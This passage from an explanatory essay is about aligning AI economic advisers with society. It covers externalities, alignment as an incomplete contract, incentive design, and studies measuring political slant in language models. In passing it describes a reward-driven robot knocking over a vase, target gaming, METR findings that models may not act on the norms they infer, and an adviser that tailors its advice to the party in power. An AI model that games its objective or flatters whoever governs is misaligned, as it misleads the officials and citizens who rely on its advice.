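The difference between direct and social alignment matters when a policy harms people the government doesn't answer to. Suppose a steel subsidy would create 20,000 jobs at home and destroy 15,000 in a neighbouring country. A directly aligned adviser would count the 15,000 lost jobs only if the ministry that runs it cares about them. A socially aligned adviser would count them either way, because they are externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated. It could still recommend the subsidy after weighing those losses as society would.

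"Society" could mean a town, a country or all of humanity, and larger groups usually agree on less. An adviser that served everyone affected by its policies would therefore have fewer clear instructions than one that served a single ministry. A ministry might also refuse to pay for an adviser that valued foreigners' jobs as much as its own voters'. Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment needs laws and norms as well as better engineering, because the people who run a system often have no reason to consider the harm it does to others.

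Good intentions don't remove the need for those laws. In Korinek and Balwit's account, even a perfect altruist becomes a dictator if they act on a mistaken idea of what society wants, or if society changes its mind. An adviser that learned the public's values in 2026 and still applied them in 2046 would have the same fault, even if it had learned them accurately. It would need regular elections whose results could change its objective.

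In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared the alignment problem to incomplete contracts. Bank of England staff later made the same comparison for the Bank's remit. Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee everything and writing it all down would cost too much. People sign them anyway because courts and shared norms fill the gaps. If a firm hires someone to carry boxes across a room and a vase is in the way, the worker walks round it, even though the contract has no clause about vases. A robot rewarded for moving boxes quickly may knock it over.

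A government's instruction to reduce unemployment is also incomplete. A human official knows that meeting the target by moving people on to sickness benefits could lead to questions from a parliamentary committee. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need some way of filling gaps as people do, by working out what their community would approve of and considering the likely penalty for acting otherwise. A language model has been trained on many laws, judgments and arguments about fairness, so it can probably make good guesses about the missing terms, though the METR tests suggest that it may not act on them.

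Economists also have advice on writing such contracts. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when part of a job is hard to measure, an employer may do better with weak incentives for the measurable part. For an adviser, that would mean giving the unemployment rate a limited role in its training and relying more on people's judgement of whole plans. Some kind of court would still have to settle what the contract leaves out. A parliamentary committee could rule on disputed recommendations and publish its reasons, and the developers could train later versions of the adviser on those decisions.

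### The values an adviser starts with

A language model's output already reflects opinions from its training text, and its developers add more by rewarding some answers over others. In 2024, David Rozado gave 24 conversational models 11 political tests, and most of the results were left of centre.

Questionnaires are a weak way of measuring a model's political slant. Paul Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave substantially different answers to one popular test when they could reply freely instead of picking from a list. Questionnaires also don't resemble how most ministers would use an adviser. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used a more realistic test, showing over 10,000 Americans the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw most of the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral,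 people found the answers less slanted.

A model's political leaning may vary between economic questions. Suyash Fulay and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained only to prefer true statements over false ones also came to prefer left-leaning political statements. The effect was strong for labour unions, energy and climate, but weak or reversed for taxes. A government could therefore get advice that leans left on wage bargaining and right on income tax, even though nobody chose that combination.

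In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of whether a model helps equally well when the same request comes from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used Claude to grade it, so its own model's score deserves some caution. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Even a model that can write equally good essays for both sides must recommend one interest rate. No value of λ is neutral, so officials should measure how an adviser weighs jobs against inflation, then accept or change that weighting. They could repeatedly give it the earlier choice between policy A (2% inflation and 6% unemployment) and policy B (4% inflation and 4.5% unemployment), varying the wording and gradually lowering the unemployment rate under A. If the adviser switches from B to A when that rate reaches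 5.5%, its λ is about 2, and ministers can decide whether they agree. Officials should also repeat the test with a different governing party named in the question. If λ changes, the adviser has learned to suit its recommendations to whoever is in power.
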